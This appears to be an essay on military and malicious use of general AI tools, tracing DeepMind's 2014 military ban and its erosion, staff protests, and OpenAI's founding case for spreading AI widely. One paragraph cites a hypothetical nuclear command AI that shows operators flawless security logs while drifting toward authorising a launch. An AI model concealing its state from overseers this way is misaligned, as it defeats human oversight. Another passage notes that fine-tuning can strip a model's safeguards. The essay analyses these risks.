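# Military and malicious use of general AI tools, and how early AI developers responded

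## What makes general AI tools usable by armies and criminals

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people normally need intelligence, such as recognising faces, translating a letter or finding a mistake in computer code. Much of today's AI is general, meaning that a company trains one model and users adapt it to purposes the company did not choose. A hospital can use the model to sort scans, a fraudster can use it to write convincing emails, and an army can use it to do paperwork or choose targets. The organisations that first built such tools said early on that they expected this, and presented their work as a way to steer the technology toward public benefit. From 2014 onward they also tried practical safeguards, some aimed at criminals and some at armies.

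### Dual use

Armies and criminals can use general AI tools because these tools are dual use, a term for anything that can serve both helpful and harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, gives the example of research that could improve healthcare or help someone develop a biological weapon.

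Many ordinary objects, such as kitchen knives, are dual use, but AI is a harder case because it has such a wide range of uses. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called it dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". A program that searches software for security holes helps both owners who want to patch them and attackers who want to exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels needs nearly the same abilities as one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues doubted that researchers could avoid the problem just by not building harmful systems, since many of the tasks most worth automating are themselves dual use.

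An export official can inspect a missile guidance unit and decide who may buy it, because the unit has only one use. Inspecting a general AI model tells the official much less. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the weaponisation of AI, proposes judging a system by what its users intend and what it can do right away. Under that test, a crop-monitoring model stays outside the controls if it would need substantial retraining to identify military targets. A large general model with benign users also stays outside them, as long as nobody can point to a credible misuse. That condition seems hard to meet for a model with millions of users.

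The ease of copying AI software adds to the risk of misuse. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that once a developer has trained a face recogniser, running it on another camera feed costs far less than hiring another analyst. Other groups also often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. A lack of software is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker, though he may well run short of hardware, because powerful computers and drones still cost money.

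Developers can sometimes teach a model the harmless uses of a skill while withholding some of the knowledge needed for harmful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which developers filtered the training data and got models that knew much less about biological threats. The paper leaves open whether this can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

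### One image recogniser, three users

A hypothetical model that finds objects in aerial photographs could help a rancher count cattle, a mountain rescue team look for lost hikers, or an army mark vehicles for a strike. In all three cases, the model draws boxes around shapes in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. This raises the question of which uses the model's maker can see and which it can refuse.

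During training, the developer sees and chooses every picture, so it could leave out tanks and rocket launchers. This would prevent less military use than it seems to, because armies also use ordinary trucks, and a soldier on a hillside looks a lot like a hiker. At this stage, the developer can rule out military use completely only by not building the model.

The maker then chooses how to release the model. It can keep the model on its own or a partner's servers and let customers send pictures in (a hosted model), or it can publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download (open weights). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for rationing access to the strongest models, lists what a host can do: watch usage, limit its rate, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or shut the model down.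 Casper and colleagues add checks on who the customer is. The maker can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Websites that host the files can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined user can keep a copy or find one elsewhere.

Next, the user fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on their own pictures, such as the rancher's photographs of his breed of cow or the army's photographs of armoured vehicles. If this happens on the maker's servers, the maker can inspect the pictures and refuse, but it won't know about fine-tuning done on the army's own machines. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals the maker built in. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a maker can at best make removing them tedious.

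In the last stage, the customer runs the model on a host's service, and the host can see the pictures that arrive. The customer's purpose is easy to guess from a field of cows, but a column of trucks on a road could come from a traffic department, an insurer or an artillery unit, and the model would draw the same boxes around the trucks for each of them. The host can check the account and refuse it, but it can't see whether the customer later turns a count of vehicles into a list of targets. On that, the maker has only the customer's word or a contract.

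Even so, hosting is not clearly the better choice. The rescue team may be working in a valley with no signal and would much rather have the model on a laptop. Open weights also let outsiders test a model for flaws and let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the maker cannot see what people do with a model that runs on their own machines.

### A drug-discovery model turned around

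The image recogniser is invented, but a small drug company ran a real experiment of this kind. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines, which partly involves avoiding toxic molecules. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how someone might misuse such software. Its staff had never considered this, so Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins investigated by changing their model to seek toxic molecules.

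The model proposed about 40,000 molecules, which took less than six hours of machine time according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the company's scoring rated as even more toxic. Urbina remarked that the run looked no different from the company's ordinary work, which makes it a clear example of dual use.

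The number counts predicted molecules. The team neither made nor tested any of them, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), published by King's College London, which employs Filippa Lentzos, one of the study's co-authors. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice, and that new restrictions might be premature without better evidence. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins answered, in effect, that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon.

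Both can be right, since having a list of candidates is some way from having a weapon. The advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty watchdog, later took a position close to Fertig's. They concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that misuse of these tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. They also want the OPCW to use the same tools to anticipate new threats.

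Urbina and his co-authors proposed putting such models behind a hosted interface and checking users before giving them access, so that the maker could still see how the models were used and refuse requests.

### Criminals, armies and systems that go wrong

Early developers often spoke of "misuse" or "danger" in a way that ran three separate worries together.

Malicious use occurs when criminals, propagandists, terrorists or hostile states deliberately use an AI system to do harm. The system may work exactly as its user intends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a schematic function in which what a person can do with AI help depends on what that person could do alone, what the AI can do, and what outside access is available. On this view, a safeguard has to address the person and the use as well as the model.

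Military adoption is the lawful or state-approved use of AI by armed forces. The customer is usually known and may be the developer's own government. Many people think some of these uses are wrong, while many others think a democracy's army should have the best tools available. The boundary between military and malicious use is sometimes unclear. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Read literally, that definition covers a fair amount of ordinary warfare. They acknowledged that readers could disagree about what counts as malicious.

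Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Nobody involved has to want any harm.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not work for another. Checking customers' identities can catch fraudsters, but it won't stop a defence ministry that signs up under its own name. A contract can limit what the ministry does with the tool, though a fraudster will ignore it. Neither measure fixes a model that behaves in ways its operators don't expect.

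A single system can also raise more than one of these worries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an imagined nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless security logs while its internal processing drifts toward authorising a launch. In this scenario, the army adopted the system lawfully, and the danger comes from misalignment.

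### From paperwork to autonomous weapons

Military uses of AI range from office work to attacking targets. Software can help with paperwork and logistics, such as predicting which spare parts a base will need. It can also sort intercepted messages or surveillance video; a US military project, for instance, ran Google's free TensorFlow software on drone footage. Targeting systems suggest or rank targets, but a person decides. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

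The image recogniser could serve at each of these points. It can count trucks in a depot, follow a convoy, suggest which vehicle to hit, or guide the munition. These uses differ in how much a person still decides after the software has marked the objects in an image. *The LLM Mirage* counts even logistics, intelligence analysis and electronic warfare (jamming, for example) as possible weaponisation, on the grounds that a system that reduces the time or skill an attacker needs can be as dangerous as one that fires.

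AI researchers' first big public stand concerned autonomous weapons. On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on them. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and researchers at Google and Facebook signed it. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed within a day.

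The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warns of an arms race in autonomous weapons, which its signatories thought would be feasible within years. They granted that such weapons might spare the owner's soldiers, but argued that this would make wars easier to start. If any major military power pushed ahead, they wrote, a global race was "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become as common as the Kalashnikov, the cheap, mass-produced rifle used in wars all over the world. They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would not need rare and costly materials, so every significant army could make them in large numbers. They expected the weapons to eventually reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

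The argument is that armies should hold back from autonomous weapons partly because malicious users would get them next. The proposed ban is its weak point. The signatories were encouraged by the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, but if autonomous weapons need no special materials, inspectors have little to look for. The ban was also limited to offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", which left out remotely piloted drones whose targets people choose. It didn't cover logistics, analysis or targeting advice either, so a researcher could sign in good conscience and still sell an army software for those purposes.

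Governments have not agreed on a ban. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to work out possible rules by 2028. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, according to activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The signatories seem to have been right that the weapons were close, though the weapons have not yet become as common as Kalashnikovs.

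### The developers and their safeguards

With no treaty, much depended on what the developers would allow. Five companies matter most. DeepMind is a London laboratory founded in 2010 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Google, the search and cloud-computing company, bought DeepMind in 2014 and published TensorFlow the following year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders hoped that spreading many AIs among many people would restrain bad actors. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and offers its Llama models as open weights. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and sells access to them as a hosted service.

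Early AI developers collectively tried seven kinds of safeguard. Terms of sale let founders set conditions when a bigger company buys theirs. Developers can distribute a tool widely, in the hope that defenders with good tools will outnumber attackers. They can also withhold a release, or publish smaller versions first and look for signs of misuse. Written principles publicly commit a company to refusing certain work. Usage policies set rules for customers, and hosts monitor use to check whether customers follow them. Contract limits bind one named buyer, typically a government, and are the only safeguard of the seven written for a customer who may use the model where its developer cannot monitor it.

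## DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 and its ban on military use

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Google's money and computers for their work on AGI, but they agreed to sell only if Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and kept DeepMind's work away from armies and intelligence agencies. Twelve years later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) use its Gemini models, which DeepMind develops, on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

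The founders may have given up money for these conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian in 2017 that as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and DeepMind took it partly because of the promised board, though he had not seen the details of the negotiations. Facebook apparently wanted the company too, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* (2014).

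One of Tallinn's worries was an arms race in autonomous weapons, and Google's other purchases made this worry reasonable. Lin and Selinger (2014) noted in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military.

### What is on record

The agreement is not public. Outsiders learned of the ethics board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it.

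The evidence for the military ban comes mostly from Hassabis. In October 2014 the BBC programme *Newsnight* showed a video interview with him, apparently his first official one since the sale. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who was a guest in the studio, wrote in her transcript, *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*, that the video emphasised that Google had agreed not to give DeepMind's software to the US military. A year later, at a public lecture in London, an audience member accused Hassabis of having taken "the Yankee dollar". He replied that people high up at Google had liked the idea of an ethics committee, and added: "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications." Bell (2015) recorded the exchange in *Will smart machines out-create us?*. That remark alone could describe a term of the contract or just DeepMind's own policy.

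The clearest wording of the ban is in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), an essay by Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind that year. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out "military or intelligence purposes" for any technology that came out of DeepMind.

It seems safe to conclude that Google made some promise of this kind. Hassabis described it on national television within nine months of the sale, when Google could easily have corrected him. When Perrigo (2025) said in the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis had signed a contract to this effect, Hassabis didn't dispute it.

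The ban's wording is much less certain. Bryson's summary mentions only the US military, while the later versions cover any military. Hassabis spoke of "intelligence", but TIME's 2024 report on a staff protest used the word "surveillance", which police forces also carry out. In Turner's version, the ban covers only what DeepMind produces, so Google's other AI teams could still work for an army.

*DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) gives the fullest description of the ethics board, but it also has the weakest sourcing. Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", drawn up by senior London barristers, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. He had this from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, and another unnamed source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to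 answer detailed questions about it.

### Who could enforce the terms

A condition of sale is a promise from the buyer to the sellers. It has more force than a public statement of values because the sellers can, in principle, go to court if the buyer breaks it. DeepMind's sellers were its founders and other shareholders. An engineer who joined in 2020 was not a party to the deal, and neither were people targeted with weapons.

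The sellers were badly placed to enforce the ban. The founders now worked for Google, and much of their reward still depended on staying there. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million and reported, again from an unnamed source, that Google's parent company Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their money. The early investors had made about fifty times their investment and had little reason to sue. The parties to a contract can also usually agree to drop a term without telling anyone else.

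As a standing body with legal powers, the ethics board might have solved part of this problem by taking on the job of objecting. But if Hodson's sources were right, its powers concerned AGI, which didn't exist yet. In 2017 Suleyman described the board's subject as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* (2017). The board would probably not have reviewed a ministry's rental of an ordinary image recogniser from Google's cloud business. So the ban on military use, which could matter at any time, may have had no body to enforce it.

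The founders had more practical leverage because they could threaten to leave, though the threat would work only while they were willing to carry it out. Hodson found that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would have hated to lose them all to Facebook.

Bryson objected to the ban for a different reason. She told *Newsnight* that she disliked the suggestion that the technology was fine as long as the military didn't have it. She said that war kills a fifth as many people as murder, and called the focus on the military a red herring. She had a point that the promise would do nothing about criminals, but that isn't much of a reason to do without it.

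### An ethics board in secret

DeepMind never publicly named the board's members. In 2015 Hassabis told the BBC that Google was still setting up the board (*Google's Demis Hassabis*, 2015). The following January he told The Guardian that it had convened and was "progressing very well", and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later, DeepMind would not confirm whether the board had officially met. TIME later reported that it met only once.

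Secrecy made it hard for anyone outside the board to use it as a check. A worried employee didn't know which members to approach, and a journalist couldn't ask them whether Google had consulted them about a contract. Members who resigned in protest would first have had to explain that they had been on the board. Outsiders also couldn't tell when the board stopped meeting.

DeepMind took a different approach with a separate panel for its work with British hospitals. That panel had named members, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. It planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman promised that members would be unpaid and free to speak publicly.

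The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence about the board. He told The Guardian that the main board dealt with long-term issues, so doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. He also couldn't think of another small company that had got its buyer to accept oversight like this. DeepMind said that outside experts needed time to learn about AI. Both are fair reasons for a slow start, but neither explains why the members' names had to be secret. The question of military use also came up long before AGI.

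### The 2018 pledge and the loss of independence

In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed. Unlike the 2015 open letter, in which researchers asked governments for a ban, the 2018 pledge was a promise about the signatories' own conduct.

Unlike the 2014 agreement, the pledge was public, but it covered much less. Like the 2015 letter, it left out logistics, analysis and targeting advice. The only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment. The word "support" is also hard to interpret, because someone who sells a general model to an army that wants autonomous weapons might be supporting their development, or might just be selling software.

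DeepMind was meanwhile becoming less independent of Google. Its leaders tried to secure more autonomy in 2021 and failed, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain. By then, Google's company-wide AI Principles had replaced the ethics board, and TIME noted that they did not rule out selling AI to militaries. Two company executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chair DeepMind's current internal review group, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

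After the merger, the 2014 ban would have stopped Google from selling its leading models to any army, if it still held and covered everything that came out of DeepMind. But Google put DeepMind's technology into its cloud services and sold them to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. Perrigo wrote in 2025 that the pledge "is no more". It is unclear when it ended or whether anyone formally cancelled it.

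### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a protest letter that began circulating inside the company on 16 May 2024. They cited reports of Google's contracts with military organisations. They said the letter was not about the politics of any particular conflict, though they linked to a TIME report on Google's contract with the Israeli military.

The signers demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new body to prevent such access in future. This body would in effect have been another ethics board, but with a brief that covered current uses of the technology.

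Google answered that it complied with its AI Principles. It said its Israeli cloud contract, Project Nimbus, was for government ministries that had accepted its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signer told TIME that this statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

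At a staff meeting that June, Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms legally bound its cloud customers. This did not address the signers' main complaint, which was about armies using a general tool. An army can use such a tool for weaponry even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

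Google's acceptable use policy forbade customers to use its products for violence that can cause death or serious harm. But several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has limited insight into what government customers do on its infrastructure. Google might therefore be unable to tell whether a government customer was breaking the policy. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

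### Turner's proposal

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for all lawful uses. Turner tried to stop Google from agreeing. Most of what follows is his own account of the attempt, from *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might care a lot about losing one or two people it couldn't replace. He settled on Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project and had already publicly criticised the government's immigration officers. Within a day or two, Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. Dean then signed a brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing its terms, publicly breaking with Google's silence. Over lunch, Turner wanted Dean to go further and threaten to resign. He believes Dean never did, but this is a guess based on the contract,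 which he thinks would otherwise have contained at least some binding limits.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. By his account, experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees did a first review, and the senior staff never got back to him. A few weeks later Google signed, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He left on 9 June.

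Google said it was proud to support national security. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider told The New York Times in April that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". An officer who watches over a group of drones without approving each strike might count as appropriate oversight, but the drones would still be autonomous weapons. According to Turner, Google also signed away its ability to restrict uses. If so, it could not hold its customer to that view.

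Dean left Google in August. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his 2018 pledge by leaving, though he admitted that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon contract. The link looks doubtful because, according to the Chinese report *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职* (Li, 2026), Dean left to found a company with a long-time colleague, and a Google spokesperson called the parting friendly and said that Google would invest.

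### The union bid and a resignation

Other employees sought leverage through unions rather than through one famous colleague. In May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 98% backed the bid in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind. This is weak evidence of opinion across the whole office, because only union members voted and the number of members isn't public. DeepMind replied that there had been no vote to unionise and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

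The staff behind the bid want Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the limits on weapons and surveillance that it removed from its AI Principles in February 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse is probably the easiest demand to win, since Google could grant it without cancelling a contract.

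Talks on voluntary recognition went badly. John Chadfield of the CWU accused management of sending the matter to human resources as a "box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that handles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 posts would be covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and respected employees' right to decide.

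At the start of December, the staff were still waiting for the ballot. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of employees at 1,200 and reports that organisers hope more than half will vote. If the union wins, Google must by law respect the result. The union would then be the first of these safeguards backed by an outside authority, although its right to negotiate would fall well short of a veto over contracts.

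Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. The day after news of the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she resigned. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she objected to what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli militaries, whereas several AI researchers who quit that autumn feared that AI might turn on humanity. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm.

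### Whether a seat at the table is enough

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to secure safety in a "trustless" way, meaning that it would hold even if the people involved could not rely on one another. He later stopped relying on formal structures and focused on "creating real trust", so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up.

This argument has some merit. The 2014 arrangements were about as formal as a small company could hope for, and they still faded away. An insider with influence over the chief executive may also prevent things that outsiders never hear about. The Pentagon was also hard to refuse, and when Anthropic did, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk.

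Turner replies that Hassabis secured no binding terms when it mattered, though he had a seat at the table for every contract Turner complains of. If Hassabis's influence could not secure an enforceable limit on autonomous weapons then, Turner asks when it would. Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but says the final terms were near the worst he had imagined. Turner also anticipated the objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal anyway. Even if that is right, it hardly helps Hassabis, since it would mean that his seat gave him no influence over that decision either.

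Perhaps nobody overruled Hassabis. In 2025 he told Perrigo that the world had become much more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that AI companies needed to work with governments. He also argued that freely downloadable models had changed the situation, because anyone could already use them for anything. He called it a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought DeepMind was the best in the world. He denied that he had compromised, saying "Nothing's changed about our principles," and that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms.

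That is hard to reconcile with the promise of 2014, which Hassabis described as a flat ban with no weighing of benefits. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, and many people who want democracies to be well armed would agree with him. But a safeguard that consists of one person's judgement changes whenever that person does, and people write a ban into a contract so that it still binds them after their reasons have changed.

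So Turner seems to have the stronger argument about the seat. His call for binding contracts needs some care, because DeepMind apparently had one, but nobody outside the company could see a breach and act on it. To close that gap, Turner also asks for independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) described the move as going "upstairs". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had led the lab's technical work, took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Any trust Hassabis had built up was personal and does not automatically pass to Kavukcuoglu.

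Hassabis still supports some formal structures. In July he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies that build the most advanced models, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He modelled the proposal on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

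## OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the case for spreading AI widely

DeepMind's founders tried to keep their technology away from armies by attaching conditions to the company's sale to Google. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, and when they launched their laboratory in December 2015, they argued that AI would be safest if many people had it, because then neither Google nor a lone criminal could dominate everyone else. Within a month, two of them had privately agreed that OpenAI should share less as the technology improved.

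The best evidence of the founders' thinking is their email, much of which came out during a lawsuit between two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it. The collection is probably incomplete because the emails came out through a legal dispute, but the founders wrote the early ones years before the lawsuit.

### Altman's plan for a rival to Google

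On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that he had been wondering whether humanity could stop itself from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so people in the field and have some sort of non-profit hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

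If nobody can stop AI, it follows only that somebody will build it. To conclude that Altman and Musk should be the ones, you also have to believe that they would handle it better than Google and that one more competitor wouldn't make everyone hurry. Altman didn't argue for either in his email. Musk did have a view on the first. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news because its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world".

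Altman set out the details of the plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Although this first version of the plan was meant to spread power widely, five people from the technology business would govern the laboratory: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Staff would keep discussing which work to publish and which to hold back. Musk agreed to all of it.

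In November Altman proposed a safeguard that was more specific than most of what the founders wrote that year. A board made up of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders would have to consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The bylaws would contain this rule, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to it.

The consent rule was still only a plan, and its threshold for review was high. A tool for writing fraudulent emails or an image recogniser that picks out trucks for an air strike does not endanger humanity as a whole, so the board might never have reviewed either. Musk replied the same day but did not address the rule. He objected to the link with Y Combinator and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. OpenAI (2024) later published the exchange to show that Musk had doubted the non-profit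 structure from the start.

### What the announcement promised

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both misalignment and malicious use, but it did not mention military use.

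Three days before OpenAI published its announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, Musk told Altman that the whole point of it was to attract top talent, and that everyone would read the opening summary. Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wrote in that summary that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever was its research director. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the same words at the time.

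On the company's website today, the announcement by OpenAI (2015) reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without the condition on sharing that appears in the longer wording. Musk and Altman's drafts of 8 December also lacked that condition, and a blogger who quoted the announcement six days after the launch gave the shorter wording.

OpenAI's firm commitments were limited to strongly encouraging its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and sharing any patents with the world. Researchers could still decline to publish, but the press took this as a promise to publish everything. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Altman also told the journalist Steven Levy, who interviewed him and Musk, that anything the group developed would be available to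 everyone.

OpenAI's freedom from financial pressure depended on donors, who had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever the others didn't. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million.

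### Levy's question about Dr. Evil

Levy asked the obvious question: if he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's work, wouldn't OpenAI be empowering him? Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman's answer comes down to this:

1. Most people are good.
2. If many people have AIs of similar strength, the AIs of the good majority can together contain those of the occasional bad actor.
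3. If one AI is vastly stronger than all the others, nothing can counteract it when it goes wrong or when Dr. Evil gets hold of it.
4. So it is safer to spread AI widely than to let it concentrate in one place.

Altman was betting that even if AI gave Dr. Evil some help, it would help everyone else more. He also compared only two possible worlds, one with many AIs and one with a single dominant AI. His comparison left out a world where a handful of companies rent out hosted models, which is roughly how most people get the strongest AI today.

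The answer addresses malicious use but offers little on military adoption. Dr. Evil is an occasional wrongdoer whom other people can outnumber, while an army is usually the strongest force in its country and may be acting lawfully. Giving similar AI to every army might produce a stable balance, or it might produce the arms race that the signatories of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons feared. The premise that most people are good doesn't help much in judging which would happen.

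The founders don't seem to have relied on the argument when they thought about a rival state. In July 2017 Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path from a research non-profit to a for-profit company that also built hardware, and then to a "Government project" dated "??". Neither Musk nor Brockman suggested that everyone else's AIs would keep China's in check.

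### What the argument takes for granted

Altman's second premise holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength. Publishing code gives everyone the same methods, but not the same computers. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had defended the secrecy of DeepMind's ethics board, examined the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper that circulated in 2016 and was published in a journal in 2017. He wrote that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data will largely determine who is ahead. People who already have wealth and power would then tend to have more influence over AI.

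OpenAI soon faced this problem itself. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computer cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". This was an odd goal for an organisation whose theory of safety depended on nobody having such an advantage. He could have argued that a laboratory has to be at the front to influence how others use AI, but that is a different theory of safety from spreading AI widely.

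The argument for many AIs also depends on defence keeping up with attack, which could well happen with software but not with germs. A hospital whose AI is as good as a criminal's may be able to patch a hole before he uses it. But Bostrom gives the example of a microbe that wrecks the natural environment and is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. In that case, each additional person with the technology makes a release more likely, and it doesn't help that most people are good, because one release is enough.

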